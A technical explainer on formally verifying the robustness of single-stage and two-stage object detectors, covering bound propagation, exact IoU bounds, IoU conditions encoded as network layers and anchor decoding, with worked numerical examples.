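# Formal robustness verification of single-stage and two-stage object detectors

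## What does it mean to verify an object detector?

An object detector is a program that takes an image and returns a list of the objects in it. Each entry holds a rectangle (the bounding box), a class label such as "car" or "runway", and a score. The list has no fixed length, so an empty road may yield no entries and a traffic jam may yield dozens. Modern detectors consist of a neural network followed by a few steps of ordinary code. Engineers want to use them in cars, trains and aircraft, where a missed or misplaced object can cause an accident.

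Neural networks sometimes fail on images that a person could not tell apart from ones the networks handle well. Researchers usually look for such images with adversarial attacks, optimisation procedures that adjust the pixels step by step, within set limits, until the output is wrong. But an attack can miss an image that makes the network fail. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) shows a handwritten "eight" on which an attack with 200 steps and ten restarts never changed the network's answer. An exhaustive search within the same limits then found an image that the network read as a "two". Formal robustness verification aims to prove that no image within the limits makes the network fail.

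### One image through a detector

Detectors are either single-stage or two-stage. A single-stage detector, such as YOLO ("You Only Look Once") or SSD (Single Shot MultiBox Detector), predicts all boxes, classes and scores in one pass over the image. A two-stage detector, such as Faster R-CNN, first proposes regions and then classifies and refines each one. *YOLO9000* (Redmon and Farhadi, 2016) introduced the second version of YOLO, which is a good first example because a cut-down copy of it is now a verification benchmark.

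YOLOv2 takes an image of 416 × 416 pixels. Its convolutional layers shrink the image by a factor of 32, leaving a grid of 13 × 13 cells that each represent a patch of 32 × 32 pixels. The cell containing an object's centre is responsible for detecting that object, a rule from the original YOLO paper, *You Only Look Once* (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2015). Each cell has five anchor boxes, which are fixed reference rectangles, some tall and some wide, whose shapes come from clustering the boxes in the training data. For each anchor, the network outputs 25 numbers. Four are offsets that shift and resize the anchor, one becomes the confidence score, and 20 are used to score the 20 classes of Pascal VOC, a standard detection dataset. The network therefore produces 13 × 13 × 5 = 845 candidate boxes, whatever the image shows.

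The offsets still need decoding into coordinates. Write σ for the logistic function, σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Suppose the centre of a car lies in column 6, row 4 of the grid (counting from zero), and take an anchor three cells wide and two cells high. With some made-up raw outputs, YOLOv2's decoding runs like this:

| Raw output | Decoding | Result |
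| --- | --- | --- |
| t₁ = 0 | column + σ(t₁) = 6 + 0.5 | centre at pixel 208 from the left |
| t₂ = 1.1 | row + σ(t₂) = 4 + 0.75 | centre at pixel 152 from the top |
| t₃ = 0.2 | anchor width × exp(t₃) = 3 × 1.22 | width 117 pixels |
| t₄ = −0.1 | anchor height × exp(t₄) = 2 × 0.90 | height 58 pixels |
| t₅ = 2 | σ(t₅) | confidence score 0.88 |

The logistic function keeps the centre inside its own cell, and the exponential keeps the width and height positive. Neither function is linear, which causes no problems in normal use but complicates proofs.

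To compare two boxes, the field uses intersection over union (IoU), the area the boxes share divided by the area they cover together:

IoU(A, B) = area(A ∩ B) / area(A ∪ B)

Intersection over union (IoU) is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. It is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that do not touch. If a box of 100 × 100 pixels is shifted 20 pixels right and 20 down, the original and the shifted copy share 80 × 80 = 6,400 pixels and together cover 20,000 − 6,400 = 13,600, so their IoU is 0.47. The same shift applied to a box of 400 × 400 pixels gives an IoU of 0.82. The same error in pixels therefore matters much more for small objects. Evaluations often count a detection as correct when its IoU with the true box exceeds 0.5, a threshold that is largely a convention. *YOLOv3* (Redmon and Farhadi, 2018) quotes an earlier finding that people struggle to tell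 an IoU of 0.3 from one of 0.5 by eye.

The confidence score also depends on IoU. Training pushes this score towards the probability that the box holds an object, multiplied by the IoU between the box and the object. The detector then multiplies the score by the class probability. If the car in the example has a class probability of 0.9, its final score is 0.88 × 0.9, or about 0.79.

Ordinary code handles the remaining steps. It first drops every box whose score falls below a threshold. Several boxes on the same car usually survive, because neighbouring cells and different anchors respond to it. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes the duplicates: it keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes every box of the same class whose IoU with it exceeds a set limit, and repeats this with the remaining boxes. *Improving Object Detection With One Line of Code* (Bodla, Singh and colleagues, 2017) points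 out that NMS can fail even without an attack. When two horses stand close together, it can delete the second horse's box as a duplicate of the first.

A two-stage detector repeats many of the same steps. In *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015), a small network slides over the image features and predicts offsets and an "object or not" score for nine anchors at every position. NMS reduces these to a few hundred region proposals. A second network then cuts out the features inside each proposal, assigns a class and corrects the box, and a final NMS produces the list of detections. The second network's input therefore depends on the first network's output, a complication that a later section discusses.

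### The query and its verdicts

Verifying a detector means answering a precise question about it. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) defines a verification instance as a network, a condition on its input, a condition on its output, and a time limit.

The input condition describes the perturbation set, meaning all the changed versions of an image that the proof must cover. The commonest choice allows every pixel value to move by at most ε:

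B(x₀, ε) = { x : |x − x₀| ≤ ε for every pixel value }

Here x₀ is the original image, with pixel values scaled to lie between 0 and 1. At ε = 1/255, each pixel value can go up one step, go down one step or stay the same. A colour image of 416 × 416 pixels has 519,168 values, so the set contains 3 to the power 519,168 images, a number with nearly 250,000 digits and far too many to test individually. Most verifiers treat pixel values as real numbers, so they also cover everything in between. Researchers also use sets that describe a change of brightness or a blur.

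The output condition must hold for every image in the set. In practice a verifier works on the negation and looks for one image in the set that breaks the condition. There are three possible verdicts:

- *robust*: the verifier has proved that no such image exists;
- *not robust*: it has found a counterexample;
- *unknown*: its bounds were too loose, or time ran out.

A verifier is sound if it never calls a property proved when the property is false. It is complete if it settles every query, given enough time. A fast method that often answers "unknown" can still be sound. The competition's scoring suggests that the field values soundness over completeness. A correct verdict, whether that the property holds or that it fails, earns 10 points, "unknown" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150.

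Verifiers are usually proved sound for real numbers, but computers run networks in rounded arithmetic, so the guarantee may not cover the network as it runs. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) adds that some verifiers rely on general-purpose solvers whose heuristics can break soundness. The 2026 competition therefore ran every claimed counterexample through a fixed software version. The input had to lie exactly in the perturbation set. If the output violated the condition only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the tool kept its points, but the result could not overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise, which seems unavoidable for cases exactly on the boundary.

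A "robust" verdict covers only a single photograph and its neighbourhood. It doesn't guarantee anything about the next frame of the video, which is why studies report the share of test images on which a proof succeeds. The mathematics also doesn't determine how large ε should be or how much IoU is enough. *VerifIoU* (2024), a study of runway detection for aircraft, lists among its open questions at what distance a detection should be stable, and with which threshold.

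### One neuron, bounded in different ways

Almost all verifiers use bound propagation, which computes lower and upper limits for each layer's values over the whole perturbation set. A toy network with two pixels and one neuron shows how it works. The neuron is a ReLU, the most common building block of image networks. It leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

Suppose pixels x₁ and x₂ both equal 0.5 in the original image and ε = 0.1, so each lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The neuron computes z = 2x₁ − x₂ − 0.4 and outputs h = max(0, z). The network's final output is f = 2x₁ − h − 0.7, and the property to prove is that f > 0 for every input in the set.

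Interval bound propagation (IBP), the method that needs the least computation, keeps one interval per value. Gowal and colleagues represent each interval by a midpoint and a radius. The midpoint goes through the weights as usual, giving 2 × 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. The radius goes through the weights' absolute values, giving 2 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.3. So z lies in [−0.2, 0.4]. ReLU never decreases, so IBP applies it to both ends, and h lies in [0, 0.4]. IBP takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

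For the output, IBP combines the smallest possible 2x₁, which is 0.8, with the largest possible h, which is 0.4. The lower bound on f is therefore 0.8 − 0.4 − 0.7 = −0.3. Because this is below zero, the verdict is "unknown", even though the true minimum of f is +0.1 and the property holds. The bound is too low because 2x₁ is smallest at x₁ = 0.4, while h reaches 0.4 only at x₁ = 0.6. The intervals contain no information about which inputs produce their endpoints, so IBP cannot rule out this combination. In a deep network, such errors accumulate across layers.

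*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduces CROWN, which recovers some of the precision that IBP loses. CROWN bounds each neuron's activation function above and below with straight lines, then carries the resulting linear expression back, layer by layer, to the input pixels. In the example, a ReLU whose input z runs from −0.2 to 0.4 never rises above the line ⅔(z + 0.2). Substituting that line for h and writing z in terms of the pixels gives f ≥ ⅔x₁ + ⅔x₂ − 0.567, which is −0.033 at x₁ = x₂ = 0.4. This bound is far better than IBP's because CROWN keeps track of the fact that h and 2x₁ share a pixel, but it is still negative, so it falls just short of a proof.

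Branch and bound resolves an undecided query by splitting it into smaller ones. The difficulty comes from the ReLU's kink at z = 0, so the verifier treats the two sides separately. Where z ≥ 0, h = z and f simplifies to x₂ − 0.3, which is at least 0.1. Where z < 0, h = 0 and f simplifies to 2x₁ − 0.7, which is also at least 0.1. Since f is positive in both cases, the verifier returns "robust".

Neurons whose input can have either sign over the set are called unstable, and only they need splitting. Once a verifier has split all of them, no approximation remains in a ReLU network. This is how branch and bound makes an incomplete method complete. With n unstable neurons there may be up to 2ⁿ cases, and exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no method is likely to avoid this growth in the worst case. Zhang and colleagues cite an early exact solver that could take several hours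 on a network of 300 neurons, whereas CROWN needed about a minute on one processor core to compute a sound bound for a network of more than 10,000 neurons.

Much of the later progress has come from solving each case faster. In *Beta-CROWN*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found a way to include the condition of a split, such as z ≥ 0, in bound propagation on graphics processors. This made branch and bound up to a thousand times faster than versions that called a linear-programming solver for every case. Their tool, α,β-CROWN, won the competition in 2021 and again in 2026.

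### From a classifier to a detector

Researchers developed these methods mostly on image classifiers, which give one label to a whole image. A classifier's output condition is simple to express. For a digit classifier with ten classes, the true digit's score must stay above each of the other nine scores. A verifier can treat the difference between the true digit's score and each other score as one more linear layer.

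A detector has many more outputs, and the condition to verify is more complicated. YOLOv2 outputs 21,125 numbers for its 845 boxes. YOLOv3 predicts 10,647 boxes on three grids, using the grid sizes that *YOLO* (2022) lists for it (52 × 52, 26 × 26 and 13 × 13, with three anchors per cell). The size alone might be manageable, but the condition is also hard to encode. Logistic and exponential functions convert the offsets into a box, which is then used to compute a ratio of two areas that both change with the image. *Formal Verification of Deep Neural Networks for Object Detection* (Elboher, Raviv and colleagues, 2024) notes that most verifiers do not support division of one variable by another. Thresholding and NMS then choose which boxes to output, and the choice can differ between images in the perturbation set, so a proof about one box may concern a box that the detector discards.

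*LipSSD* (Lébé, Prudent and colleagues, 2026) describes certified defences for detectors as "still at an early stage" and attributes this to the same factors.

One response is to verify a weaker property on a smaller network. The YOLO benchmark described in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) uses a much smaller network than YOLOv2 and images of only 52 × 52 pixels, though it keeps the full 845 boxes. It requires that at least one box in the raw output still predict the same object with a confidence score above a threshold. This condition avoids NMS, but a proof then shows only that a good box exists among the candidates. NMS could still suppress that box in favor of a badly placed one of the same class with a higher score.

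### Three ways to fail

A classifier can fail only by giving the wrong label. Elboher and colleagues distinguish three ways a detector can fail: it can miss an object, give an object the wrong class, or report an object that does not exist. These are called vanishing, mislabelling and fabrication in the literature on attacks. A proof may rule out one of these failures without ruling out the others.

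To write the first as a formula, let G₁, G₂, … be the true boxes in the image and D₁(x), D₂(x), … the boxes that the detector returns for a perturbed image x. Let τ be the required IoU. The detector misses no object anywhere in the perturbation set if

∀x ∈ B(x₀, ε)  ∀i  ∃j :  IoU(Gᵢ, Dⱼ(x)) > τ

The property holds if, for every allowed change to the image and every true object, some returned box overlaps the object well enough. An object can therefore count as missed even when a box covers most of it. With τ = 0.5, the shifted box of 100 × 100 pixels from earlier is a miss, although it covers 64% of the object. *IoUCert* (Brückner, Mercado and colleagues, 2026) shows a more drastic case, in which a perturbation of a runway image reduced a YOLOv3 detector's IoU from 0.89 to 0.11.

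Elboher and colleagues also require at least as many returned boxes as true objects. This partly guards against one box counting as a detection of two heavily overlapping objects, but a spurious box elsewhere in the image can still bring the count up to the required number.

The wrong-class condition also requires the matching box to have the right label. Any missed object violates this condition, so proving it also rules out misses. The spurious-box condition swaps the quantifiers, so every returned box Dⱼ(x) must match some true object Gᵢ in both position and class. A detector that returns no boxes satisfies this condition on every image, and one that covers the image in boxes of every size and class can satisfy the missed-object and wrong-class conditions.

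Published proofs often cover only images with a single object, which makes much of this simpler. The networks that Elboher and colleagues verified always return exactly one box. If that box is not on the object, the detector has both missed the object and produced a spurious box, so one check covers both conditions. Brückner and colleagues treat detectors with many candidate boxes. Their single condition for the one-object case is that exactly one box remains after post-processing, with the correct class, a high enough score, and an IoU of at least τ with the true box.

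## How is a predicted box turned into a condition a verifier can check?

The first studies avoided most of a detector's complexity by using small networks that output one box for one object, directly as four numbers, with no anchor decoding or NMS. They only had to handle the IoU condition, which is awkward because it divides one changing area by another.

In *Verification for Object Detection*, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2024) calculated the IoU outside the network. Their method, also known as *VerifIoU*, uses an existing verifier to get an interval for each box coordinate, then works out the lowest IoU that those intervals allow. Elboher and colleagues (2024) instead added the IoU condition to the network as extra layers, so that an existing verifier could treat it as one more output.

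### Bounding IoU one operation at a time

A predicted box can be written as [z₀, z₁, z₂, z₃], the positions of its left, lower, right and upper edges. For a single image, these are four numbers. Over a perturbation set, bound propagation gives an interval for each one, and the verifier considers every box whose edges lie within these intervals. These include every box the network can produce over the perturbation set, so the detection is robust if the lowest IoU among them is at least τ.

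Suppose the true box runs from 40 to 60 on both axes, so its area is 400, and bound propagation puts the predicted box's left and lower edges in [38, 42] and its right and upper edges in [58, 62]. Each predicted edge can then be off by up to two pixels. The goal is to prove an IoU of at least 0.5.

The simpler of the two methods that Cohen and colleagues describe applies interval arithmetic to each step of the IoU formula. The sum of two intervals runs from the sum of their lower ends to the sum of their upper ends. Subtraction pairs opposite ends, so [a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c], because the smallest difference comes from subtracting the largest second number from the smallest first number. Division also pairs opposite ends. The two axes are identical here, so the table lists only the horizontal one.

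| Quantity | Calculation | Interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Width of the predicted box | [58, 62] − [38, 42] | [16, 24] |
| Area of the predicted box | [16, 24] × [16, 24] | [256, 576] |
| Left edge of the overlap | max([38, 42], 40) | [40, 42] |
| Right edge of the overlap | min([58, 62], 60) | [58, 60] |
| Width of the overlap | [58, 60] − [40, 42] | [16, 20] |
| Area of the overlap | [16, 20] × [16, 20] | [256, 400] |
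| Area of the union | 400 + [256, 576] − [256, 400] | [256, 720] |
| IoU | [256, 400] / [256, 720] | [0.356, 1.56] |

The union needs some care. Adding the areas of the two boxes counts their overlap twice, so the formula has to subtract it once. The largest possible union then combines the largest predicted area with the smallest overlap, 400 + 576 − 256 = 720. In symbols, if A_g is the true area, the predicted area lies between a⁻ and a⁺, and the overlap area is at least i⁻, the lower bound on IoU is

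i⁻ / (A_g + a⁺ − i⁻)

Here it comes to 256/720, or 0.356. That is below 0.5, so the verdict is "unknown".

The upper bound of 1.56 exceeds the largest possible IoU, 1, because the intervals combine values that never occur together. A union of 720 would need a predicted box of 24 × 24 pixels that overlaps the object on only 16 × 16 pixels, but the only box of that size in the family covers the whole object, so the largest union is 576. Correcting the union alone still doesn't complete the proof, because it raises the lower bound only to 256/576, or 0.44. That calculation still divides the overlap of the smallest box by the union of the largest one.

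### Why the worst box sits at a vertex

To avoid these impossible combinations, Cohen and colleagues treat IoU as one function of four coordinates and look for its true minimum over the family. IoU is neither convex nor concave, which usually makes such a search hard, but it behaves simply when only one edge of the box moves.

If the left edge of the predicted box moves while the other three stay fixed, the effect on the IoU depends on where that edge is. When it lies to the left of the object, moving it further left only adds background to the box. The overlap stays the same and the union grows, so the IoU falls. When the edge lies inside the object, moving it right cuts a strip off the overlap, which lowers the IoU. A predicted box that sticks out above or below the object may complicate this second case, because the same move also cuts background off the union, which on its own would raise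 the IoU.

The loss always outweighs the gain. Let the overlap be w wide and k high, the predicted box H high, and the union U in area. Moving the edge by a tiny distance δ takes kδ from the overlap and (H − k)δ from the union. The ratio falls if the overlap loses a larger fraction of itself than the union does:

kδ / (wk) > (H − k)δ / U, which simplifies to U > w(H − k)

The right-hand side, w(H − k), is the area of the parts of the predicted box directly above and below the overlap. The union contains both those parts and the object itself, so U is larger than w(H − k).

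The same reasoning works for the other three edges. Cohen and colleagues derive the result using partial derivatives. As any one edge moves, the IoU rises until the edge reaches its true position, then falls, staying at zero once the boxes no longer overlap. Its lowest value over an interval of edge positions is therefore at one of the interval's two ends.

Starting from any box in the family, we can move its left edge to whichever end of its interval gives the lower IoU, then do the same with the other three edges in turn. None of these moves raises the IoU, and the resulting box has every edge at an end of its interval. There are 2⁴ = 16 such boxes, the vertices of the four-dimensional region that the intervals describe, so the lowest IoU among them is the exact minimum over the whole family.

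In the example, the 16 vertices come in six kinds:

| Predicted box | Overlap | Union | IoU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shrunk on both axes (42 to 58) | 256 | 400 | 0.640 |
| Shrunk on one axis, shifted on the other | 288 | 432 | 0.667 |
| Shifted on both axes | 324 | 476 | 0.681 |
| Shrunk on one axis, stretched on the other | 320 | 464 | 0.690 |
| Shifted on one axis, stretched on the other | 360 | 520 | 0.692 |
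| Stretched on both axes (38 to 62) | 400 | 576 | 0.694 |

The exact worst-case IoU is 0.64, which proves the threshold of 0.5. Only the last calculation has changed; the network and coordinate intervals are the same as before. Checking all 16 vertices matters because setting every coordinate to its lower end, or every one to its upper end, only shifts the box, and both shifted boxes have an IoU of 0.68. A verifier that checked only those two vertices would report a minimum that is too high and would be unsound.

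If the intervals for two opposite edges overlap, the family includes boxes with no width or no height, and the method sets the lower bound to zero. Such overlap happens easily with small objects. The largest IoU is simpler to find, because it occurs when each edge is as close to its true position as its interval permits. If that maximum is below τ, every image in the perturbation set breaks the condition.

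Checking the vertices gives an exact bound for the family of boxes, but the family may contain boxes that the network never produces. Suppose a network shifts its box by up to two pixels on each axis over the perturbation set but never resizes it. The coordinate intervals are the same as in the example, and the true worst-case IoU is 0.68. The calculation still returns 0.64 because the intervals allow the left and right edges to move independently. With a threshold of 0.65, the verifier would return "unknown" for a robust detector.

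### Handwritten digits and a runway in Reykjavík

Cohen and colleagues tested both IoU bounds on two small networks. The first has two convolutional and two fully connected layers and locates handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, each 28 × 28 pixels and placed at random on a black image of 90 × 90 pixels. The second has three of each layer type and locates the runway in images of 256 × 256 pixels from LARD, a public dataset of images of runways as seen from landing aircraft. Both networks output only four coordinates, so neither can indicate that an image contains no object.

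The team selected 40 images for each task. The runway images are synthetic views of Reykjavík's domestic airport in clear weather, from 0.33 to 1.08 nautical miles away. The property required an IoU of at least 0.5 under white noise, a brightness change or a contrast change. White noise, the usual perturbation set, can change each pixel separately by up to ε, whereas a brightness change adds the same amount to every pixel.

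To get the coordinate intervals, the team compared IBP, CROWN and CROWN-IBP, a hybrid that needs less computation than CROWN because it uses plain intervals for the inner layers and linear bounds only for the final backward pass from the output. IBP's intervals were too wide to prove any case. The table shows the percentage of images on which the other combinations succeeded.

| Coordinate bounds | IoU bound | Digits, noise 0.0004 | Runways, noise 0.0004 | Runways, brightness 0.006 |
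| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CROWN-IBP | operation by operation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CROWN | operation by operation | 0 | 25.0 | 38.9 |
| CROWN-IBP | exact | 35.9 | 8.3 | 0 |
| CROWN | exact | 66.6 | 97.2 | 86.1 |

The tightness of both the coordinate intervals and the IoU bound matters. On runways with noise of 0.0004, replacing the operation-by-operation IoU bound with the exact one raised the share of cases proved from 25% to 97.2%. With the looser coordinate intervals from CROWN-IBP, the share was only 8.3% even with the exact bound. The exact bound takes longer to compute, but that time is negligible compared with the time spent on the network, so there seems to be little reason to use the operation-by-operation bound.

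The small size of the runways helps explain the gain. They cover between 70 and 706 pixels of the image, so the smallest is roughly 8 × 9 pixels. If each edge of a predicted box that size is uncertain by one pixel in either direction, the exact worst case is a 6 × 7 pixel box inside the runway, with an IoU of 42/72, or 0.58. Bounding the IoU one operation at a time gives 42/(72 + 110 − 42) = 0.30. One pixel of uncertainty therefore makes this simpler method fail, and at one and a half pixels the exact bound fails too.

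These are small experiments. The percentages in the table fit totals of 39 digits and 36 runways, so a few of the 40 images seem to have been left out, perhaps because the network missed the object to begin with. A different outcome on one runway image would change the result by almost three percentage points.

The perturbations are also small. If pixel values again run from 0 to 1, noise of 0.0004 is about a tenth of the 1/255 step between neighbouring grey levels, so the perturbation set contains no other 8-bit image. At 0.0008, about a fifth of a step, the best combination proved only 27.8% of the runway cases. The brightness result is more meaningful because 0.006 is about one and a half grey levels, but brightness changes are also easier to verify because a single number describes the whole change.

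Cohen and colleagues also tested the runway network on images from a landing approach, with a brightness change of 0.002. In one of the more distant images, the exact lower bound on IoU dropped to 0.34. They conclude that their "toy model" is unstable when the aircraft is too far away, which may well be true, but a low bound doesn't establish this without a counterexample.

All three perturbations leave the runway in the same place, so the true box can stay fixed. In a commentary on *VerifIoU*, Simone Rossetti points out that this is not the case for rotations, shifts and changes of scale. Rotating the image also rotates the runway, so comparing the prediction with the old box would count a change in the scene as a network error. The true box would need its own bounds, which depend on the same rotation angle as the image. A rotated runway also fits badly into an upright rectangle, so Rossetti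 suggests replacing the true box with a polygon.

### Writing the IoU condition into the network

Elboher and colleagues begin by getting rid of the division. The union of two boxes always has a positive area if the true box does, so multiplying both sides of the condition by it changes nothing:

IoU > τ  ⇔  A_I / A_U > τ  ⇔  A_I − τ·A_U > 0

A_I is the area of the overlap and A_U is the area of the union. Appended layers compute both areas from the predicted box and output z = A_I − τ·A_U, which is positive exactly when the IoU exceeds τ. The smallest box in the running example has z = 256 − 0.5 × 400 = 56.

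The verifier must then prove that z > 0 for every image in the perturbation set, a kind of task that existing tools accept. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on the tool that Elboher and colleagues used, describes the tool's task as proving F(x) > 0 for all x in a box-shaped region, where F can combine any nonlinear functions the tool supports.

Most of the new layers are easy to build. Each edge of the overlap is the maximum or minimum of a predicted coordinate and a true one, and the true coordinate is a constant. For example, if the predicted left edge is z₀ and the true left edge is 40, the left edge of the overlap is max(z₀, 40) = 40 + ReLU(z₀ − 40). Each maximum or minimum is therefore an ordinary ReLU with a shift, and branch and bound can split it like any other neuron.

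The areas are harder because the overlap and the predicted box each have a width and a height that depend on the image, and these must be multiplied. Elboher and colleagues describe the final condition as needing only subtraction and multiplication by a known number, which is true once the two areas are available. To compute the areas, however, the extended network must multiply pairs of its own values. This operation is not linear, and splitting ReLUs does not make it linear, so the verifier has to relax each product by enclosing it between linear bounds.

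The running example shows how much depends on the quality of these bounds. With τ = 0.5 and a true area of 400, the condition becomes

z = 1.5·A_I − 0.5·A_P − 200

where A_P is the area of the predicted box. Plain intervals give z ≥ 1.5 × 256 − 0.5 × 576 − 200 = −104, which proves nothing. Moving the formula into the network has not helped at all so far.

Linear bounds do much better. Let w and h be the width and height of the predicted box, both between 16 and 24. Bounding the ReLUs with straight lines, as CROWN does, shows that the overlap is at least ½w + 8 wide and at least ½h + 8 high. A product of two numbers that are both at least 16 is never smaller than 16 times their sum minus 256, because (a − 16)(b − 16) cannot be negative. Putting these together gives

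A_I ≥ 16 × (½w + ½h + 16) − 256 = 8(w + h)

A similar argument bounds the predicted area from above: A_P ≤ 20(w + h) − 384. Substituting both into the formula for z gives

z ≥ 12(w + h) − 10(w + h) + 192 − 200 = 2(w + h) − 8

Since w + h is at least 32, z is at least 56. This is the true minimum, and the verifier finds it without splitting anything. The linear bounds succeed because a larger box increases both the overlap and the predicted area, and these effects partly cancel in the formula.

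A verifier that carries these lines back to the pixels can bound z more tightly than the exact vertex calculation does. In the imaginary network that only slides its box, the left and right edges depend on the image in the same way, so the dependence cancels in their difference and the verifier can prove that the box is always 20 pixels wide. The overlap is then at least 18 × 18 = 324 pixels and the union at most 476. At the threshold of 0.65, where the coordinate intervals led to "unknown", z is at least 324 − 0.65 × 476 = 14.6, so the detection is provably robust.

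In real networks, the extra relaxations can loosen the bounds more than they tighten them. The error in a linear bound on a product of two factors with ranges r and s can reach rs/4, which is 16 square pixels for the predicted box in the example. If the edges were uncertain by ten pixels instead of two, it could reach 400 square pixels, the area of the object. Brückner and colleagues argue that encoding IoU as network layers suffers from loose bounds on maxima, minima and division, citing a version of the work with Raviv as first author. The formula above contains no division, but loose bounds on maxima and minima could still affect it.

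Splitting the ranges of both factors in half cuts the error to a quarter. The 2026 tutorial describes α,β-CROWN as splitting the region of possible inputs in a similar way, with tens of thousands of pieces processed in parallel on a graphics processor. This works well for networks with a handful of inputs, but a colour image of 64 × 64 pixels has 12,288, and halving the range of each one once would give 2 to the power 12,288 pieces. For images, verifiers therefore usually split neurons instead.

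### Checking the box and the class in turn

A detector with several classes must also return the right label. Elboher and colleagues therefore run two separate queries on the same network. The first checks whether z stays positive, and the second is the usual classifier query, which checks whether the true class keeps the highest score.

When there is only one predicted box, checking its position and class in separate queries is equivalent to checking them together. If both queries are proved, every image gives a good box and the right class, and a counterexample to either query is a counterexample to the combined condition. This equivalence fails with several boxes, because one box could have the right position and another the right class. Both queries would then succeed although no single box was correct.

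Running the two queries one after the other could waste a lot of time. The box query might take an hour while the class query has a counterexample that a verifier would find in seconds. The procedure therefore alternates:

1. Run the box query for T seconds, then the class query for T seconds.
2. If the verifier has proved both, return "robust". If it has found a counterexample to either, return "not robust".
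3. Otherwise double T and start again.

Because T doubles, it soon exceeds the time that any solvable query needs, and the earlier attempts increase the total time by only a constant factor. Elboher and colleagues prove that the procedure is sound and complete if the underlying verifier is. That condition matters here because the products in the IoU layers remain curved however finely the verifier splits them. Enough splitting can in principle still prove any case in which z stays clearly above zero, but many queries time out first.

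An improved version runs the faster methods first. It starts with an adversarial search on both conditions, since one successful attack is enough to decide the result. If that fails, it tries to prove both with bound propagation alone. If that also fails, it spends the remaining time on the alternating procedure. α,β-CROWN normally goes through the same stages for a single query, so the main change is to try each stage on both conditions before moving on to a slower one.

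### Comparing the verdicts

Elboher and colleagues tested their method on three datasets. They trained their own detectors, modeled on those of Cohen and colleagues, with two or three convolutional layers followed by two or three fully connected ones. They added a class output where the task needed one.

| Dataset | Image size | Classes | Class accuracy | Mean IoU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
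| MNIST digits on black | 90 × 90 | 10 | 98.4% | 0.864 |
| LARD runways | 224 × 224 | 1 | not applicable | 0.52 |
| German traffic signs (GTSRB) | 64 × 64 | 43 | 83.2% | 0.732 |

They then compared the appended layers with the interval method of Cohen and colleagues and concluded that their own approach solves significantly more queries. However, "solved" covers both "robust" and "not robust" verdicts. Cohen and colleagues set up the interval method only to prove robustness, so it returns "unknown" for every query it cannot prove robust.

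The breakdown shows that the appended layers lead because they find more counterexamples, but on the MNIST digits the best version of the interval method proves more cases robust. This is plausible given the arithmetic above, because the appended layers keep more information about the image but have to relax the products, while the vertex calculation handles the IoU step without relaxation. Which effect is larger depends on the network and the size of the perturbation.

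The number of proofs matters more to someone who wants a guarantee. Counterexamples are still useful because they show that no verifier can prove the case and that the detector itself needs fixing. But finding them doesn't require the IoU layers. An ordinary adversarial attack run before the interval method could also find them, which would make the comparison fairer.

The table lists 135 runway queries as robust, 259 as not robust and 286 as unknown. The first two add up to 394, but the stated total of solved queries is 434. A robust count of 175 would give exactly 434, so one misprinted digit is a likely explanation. Until someone confirms that, 135 is not safe to quote.

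The verifier found counterexamples for more than a third of the runway queries, probably largely because the detector's average IoU was only 0.52. Elboher and colleagues illustrate misses with a threshold of 0.5, and a detector that barely exceeds it on clean images has little margin for perturbations. The runway result may reflect how well they trained this network more than how hard runway detection is to verify.

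### ImageStars and branch-free intervals

Brückner and colleagues cite two other methods, both from 2025, that describe the set of possible outputs differently. *Robustness Verification for Object Detectors Using Set-Based Reachability Analysis*, by Chowdhury, Khandelwal and D'Souza, uses ImageStars, a representation that *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (2020) developed to verify image classifiers.

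An ImageStar describes a set of images as a central image c plus adjustable amounts of some fixed images v₁, …, vₘ:

x = c + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ

Linear inequalities limit the α's. A brightness change needs only one extra image, with the same value at every pixel, and one α for the strength of the change. A convolution is linear apart from a constant, so the verifier can apply it to c and to each v separately and get the exact output set. At a ReLU, the exact version of the algorithm splits the set wherever a value can change sign, while the over-approximate version keeps a single set and bounds the ReLU with straight lines. The size of the input set strongly affects how well both versions perform.

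This representation is useful for detectors because it expresses all four coordinates in terms of the same α's. The sliding network would have its left edge at 40 + α and its right edge at 60 + α, with α between −2 and 2. The α cancels when we compute the width, so the width is 20 for every image in the set, which separate coordinate intervals cannot express.

Nirala and Sarkar's *Towards Certified Object Detectors* still uses intervals, applying what Brückner and colleagues call "branch-free IBP" to runway detection. Brückner and colleagues class the networks in both 2025 studies as toy models, although this paper's subtitle mentions YOLO. They add that neither method supports the anchor boxes or multi-scale prediction heads used in full YOLO and SSD detectors.

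## How are anchor boxes and multi-scale prediction heads handled?

The networks in the previous section output a box's four coordinates directly. A standard SSD or YOLO network outputs offsets for hundreds or thousands of anchor boxes, so a verifier must follow those offsets through the decoding step before it can bound the IoU. IoUCert, published by Brückner and colleagues in March 2026, does this for variants of SSD, YOLOv2 and YOLOv3 on images with a single object.

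### Three decoding rules

All three detectors decode offsets into a centre, a width and a height. The table gives the horizontal formulas, and the vertical ones have the same form.

| Detector | Centre | Width |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SSD | a + v₁·t₁·p | p·exp(v₂·t₃) |
| YOLOv2 | s·(c + σ(t₁)) | s·p·exp(t₃) |
| YOLOv3, as verified | s·(c + 2σ(t₁) − 0.5) | s·p·(2σ(t₃))² |

Here t₁ and t₃ are the raw offsets and p is the anchor's width. For SSD, a is the anchor's centre, and v₁ and v₂ are constants. For YOLO, c is the grid cell's column, s is the cell's side length in pixels, and p is measured in cells. In all three rules, t₃ = 0 gives the anchor's width.

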